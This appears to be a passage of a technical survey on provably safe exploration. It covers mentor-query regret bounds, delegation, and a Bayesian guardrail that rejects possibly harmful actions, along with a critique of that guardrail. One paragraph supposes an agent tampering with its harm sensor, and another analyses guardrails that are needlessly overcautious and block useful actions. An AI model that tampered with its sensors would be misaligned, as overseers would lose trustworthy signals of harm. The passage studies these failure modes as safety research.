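The agent never observes the payoffs. It can only ask the mentor, who then acts for that round, and thereby learn what the mentor does with that input. To apply the answer elsewhere, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then

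$$\big|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\, \|x - x'\|.$$

This means that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

### Why a limited number of questions can be too few

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the agent almost certainly dies where the mentor always survives.

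Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into $f$ equal sections and gives the agent two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action has payoff 1 throughout. The other action's payoff falls from 1 at the edges of the section to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle. The agent learns nothing about one section by asking a question in another.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can know the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to at least 11.25 over all rounds, so the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 1 in 77,000.

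The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With as many sections as rounds, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would still have a fair chance of surviving.

### Learnable mentors

In this construction, knowing how the mentor behaves in one section does not help the agent predict how the mentor behaves in another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They give two versions of this condition for problems with two actions and extend the results to more actions.

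One version requires a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. It also requires that no region of inputs be much more likely than under a uniform distribution. The other version requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose each input based on what has happened so far. The class of policies that switch from one action to the other at some point between 0 and 1 has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

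The algorithm starts from a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and gives each policy a weight.

1. With a small probability $p$, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights and find the action it would take.
3. Look for an earlier input, from a round in which the agent asked because the situation was unfamiliar, where the mentor took this same action. If none lies within distance $w$, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

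Steps 1 and 2 are a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining predictions, and they make mistakes rare. Step 3 limits the loss from each mistake to at most $Lw$, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation.

For inputs with $n$ coordinates, Plaut and colleagues set $p = T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ and $w = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ mistakes, so its regret is of order

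$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+1}} \cdot L\,T^{-\frac{2}{2n+1}} = L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}},$$

and it asks about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. With one coordinate, $L = 1$ and a million rounds, this means 100,000 questions and 100 mistakes that each cost at most 0.0001, for a total regret of 0.01.

The proof works by counting mistakes and the examples needed to cover the inputs. It doesn't use entropy or confidence sets, and the agent needs no prior or posterior. The logarithm of the number of policies on the list appears in the bound on mistakes, much as the entropy of a uniform prior would.

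The agent needs to measure how similar two inputs are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to detecting unfamiliar data, which remains a hard problem in machine learning. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe over a long horizon, the agent may be too.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Survival alone is a narrow goal, and the inputs in this model, unlike the states of a decision process, do not depend on a policy's earlier choices. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. In their setting, regret is the difference in expected total reward between the mentor and the agent when each starts from the same state and acts alone.

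They use essentially the same algorithm but improve the part that asks at random. With one coordinate and a million rounds, the agent asks about 31,600 questions instead of 100,000, but the regret in the earlier model rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The main new theorem states that an algorithm with regret of at most $R$ in the catastrophe model, measured by sums of payoffs, has regret of at most $(T+1)R$ in a decision process. Let $s_t$ be the agent's state in round $t$, $s_t^{\mathrm{m}}$ the state the mentor would have reached, and $\rho(s,a)$ the reward. The proof splits the regret of each round into two parts:

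$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s_t^{\mathrm{m}}, \pi(s_t^{\mathrm{m}})) - \rho(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s_t, \pi(s_t)) - \rho(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The first part measures how much worse the agent's states are, and the second measures how much worse its actions are in those states. If one treats the rewards themselves as payoffs, the second part adds up to at most $R$ over all rounds.

To bound the first part, let $X$ be any set of states, and let an action's payoff be the probability that the process will be in $X$ in round $t$ if the mentor takes over after that action. Each action by the agent changes this probability a little, and the changes add up to the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of being in $X$. The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for any payoffs, including these. The agent's chance of being in $X$ is therefore at most $R$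 below the mentor's. This limits the first part to $R$ per round, or $TR$ in total.

The resulting regret and number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithms. The exponent is 3/4 with one coordinate and 21/22 with ten. With ten coordinates, the agent would ask in about half of a million rounds, and it would take about $10^{22}$ rounds for that fraction to fall to one in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of recorded examples to help, since the agent would not have to cover all situations by asking.

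### Mentors compared with delegation

Kosoy's delegation theorem gives a regret bound of order $M^{3/4}$ for an effective horizon $M$, the same exponent that Plaut and colleagues get when states have one coordinate. But her agent delegates only roughly $M^{1/4}$ times, while theirs asks roughly $T^{3/4}$ questions. Her bound does not get worse as the dimension of the states increases.

Kosoy's agent can ask its mentor for help so rarely because it starts with a finite list of complete hypotheses. The agent of Plaut and colleagues knows only which class the mentor's policy belongs to, so it must collect examples from all over the state space. Plaut and colleagues say that Kosoy's regret bound is linear in the number of states, but the bound in her theorem depends on the number of hypotheses instead.

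A mentor does not have to meet Kosoy's conditions for an advisor and may even make fatal mistakes, because the agent only has to do about as well as the mentor. However, the mentor must follow one fixed policy from the known class.

Plaut and colleagues know of one other regret guarantee for irreversible processes with outside help, from Maillard and colleagues (2019). In that work, the agent asks for trial runs from its current state, and in the worst case both the regret and the number of trial runs grow linearly.

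### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

If no mentor is available, an agent can still refuse to act. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. Under each hypothesis $\theta$, a proposed action $a$ has a probability of harm $h_\theta(a)$, which may depend on the history so far. Averaging these probabilities over the posterior could understate a serious danger if the true hypothesis has little weight, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

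The guardrail ranks hypotheses by posterior probability and counts a hypothesis as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It rejects $a$ if $h_\theta(a)$ exceeds a threshold $C$ for any plausible hypothesis.

Let $\theta^*$ be the true hypothesis and $p(\theta^*)$ its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\kappa < \delta\, p(\theta^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

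$$h_{\theta^*}(a) \le \max_{\theta \text{ in the set}} h_\theta(a) \quad \text{for every action, in every round}.$$

Every action that passes the check then has a true probability of harm of at most $C$.

The proof uses the same inequality that bounds the probability that Kosoy's agent discards the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth's posterior probability never falls below $\delta\, p(\theta^*)$. When this happens, the posterior probability always exceeds $\kappa$, so the truth stays in the set and the maximum over the set is at least the truth's value. The data may come from any process, including the agent's own changing behaviour.

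The condition on $\kappa$ is strict when there are many hypotheses. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ must be below 0.00005, so hypotheses with very little posterior weight can still block an action. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it must choose $\kappa$ for the smallest prior weight the guarantee should cover. Bengio and colleagues also show that the bound on the true hypothesis's posterior is tight. In their example, a misleading first observation occurs with probability $\delta$ and lowers this posterior to almost $\delta\, p(\theta^*)$, and no later observation can raise it.

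A simpler result holds when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the true hypothesis is the most probable one. Any other hypothesis with a higher product of posterior probability and probability of harm must then assign a higher probability of harm than the true one does. The guardrail therefore needs to check only the hypothesis with the highest product. But the theorem does not specify how many observations are needed for this to be safe, and an agent that learns from its own actions does not collect independent data.

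The threshold $C$ applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, causes harm with probability 0.93. To keep the total risk over 1,000 actions below 5 per cent, $C$ would have to be about 0.00005.

### Experiments with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten arms and ten yes-or-no features, where any reward above a certain level makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The setup resembles a business where profit conflicts with safety. An arm's average reward depends on which features count, and the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about which ones do. It usually prefers arms with a high expected reward under its posterior, but it does not use Thompson sampling. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

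The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. With $\kappa$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\kappa$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The theorem provides a guarantee in this problem only if $\kappa$ is below 1/1,024. The experiments therefore suggest that the guardrail is overcautious in that range, and that it has no clear advantage over the simple average at middling values of $\kappa$, where the theorem provides no guarantee.

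A second test measured how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of $\kappa$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where underestimating would have mattered less.

### No promise of reward or learning

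An agent that never acted would also satisfy the harm bound. In Kosoy's example, one of two actions leads into a trap. When the two are equally likely to lead there, a guardrail with $C = 0.1$ rejects both. The agent then learns nothing and loses the entire reward, as it would if it always took the uninformative null action.

More data may not cure the agent's overcaution. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and a pessimistic hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.001 differs from it only in predicting that a certain useful action is disastrous. Until the agent takes this action, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, and their odds stay at 500 to 1. With $\kappa = 0.0001$, the pessimistic hypothesis remains in the set forever and always blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest a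 mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a possible remedy.

Permanent caution can also be useful. Suppose that under one hypothesis the harm variable records real harm, and under another it records only what a sensor reports. The data can't distinguish the two while the sensor works. With a small enough $\kappa$, the guardrail is likely to keep both hypotheses in its set. It can then reject the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis.

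### A critique of the harm bound

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong with no author shown, argues that the guarantee assumes what it is supposed to provide. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

The post's main objection is that the bound requires the prior to give the true hypothesis positive probability. Otherwise, there is no guarantee at all. Verifying this condition would require knowing that the agent's model of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem, according to the post.

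The first part of this objection is largely right. Suppose neither of two hypotheses is true. One correctly predicts that an action is dangerous, while the other predicts ordinary observations better by 0.001 nats per round. If they start at even odds, the odds favor the second by about 22,000 to 1 after 10,000 rounds. With $\kappa = 0.0001$, the guardrail has dropped the only hypothesis that would have led it to block the action. However, the condition is slightly weaker than the post implies. The proof also works if some hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions about observations as the truth and overstates the harm.

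The guarantee requires a correct hypothesis somewhere on the list, but nobody has to know which one it is, so the charge of circularity is too strong. A longer list is more likely to contain a correct hypothesis, but it gives each hypothesis a smaller prior weight and allows more vetoes. The theorem therefore replaces the problem of finding the right model with a choice of how much caution to accept for more coverage. This is progress, although nobody can check from within the framework that the list is long enough. The entropy bound and Kosoy's theorem also assume that the truth is on the list.

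The post also objects that the theorem allows only countably many hypotheses. With a continuous prior, each hypothesis has probability zero, so no positive $\kappa$ satisfies the condition. This objection seems less serious, because the hypotheses a computer could write down are countable.

### The designs side by side

| | Baseline | Mentor | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent falls back when | a cautious estimate of its total reward would drop below $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's | it has no nearby example of the mentor taking the proposed action (it also asks at random) | the action's harm probability exceeds $C$ under some plausible hypothesis |
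| Fallback | the default action | the mentor acts for one round | the agent refuses the action |
| Guarantee | at least $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's reward at all times, and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, with high probability | added risk of catastrophe that tends to zero, or sublinear regret against the mentor in decision processes | harm probability of at most $C$ for every accepted action, with probability $1-\delta$ |
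| Assumption about the fallback | its reward is known and positive | the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and its actions are nearly as safe in similar situations | refusing to act is harmless |
| Other main assumption | one bad round costs a bounded amount | the agent can measure how similar two situations are | the truth has a prior probability above $\kappa/\delta$ |
| What the proof uses | confidence sets | limits on the number and cost of mistakes | a set of plausible hypotheses under the posterior |
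| Does the fallback teach the agent anything? | no, but it pays for experiments | yes | no |
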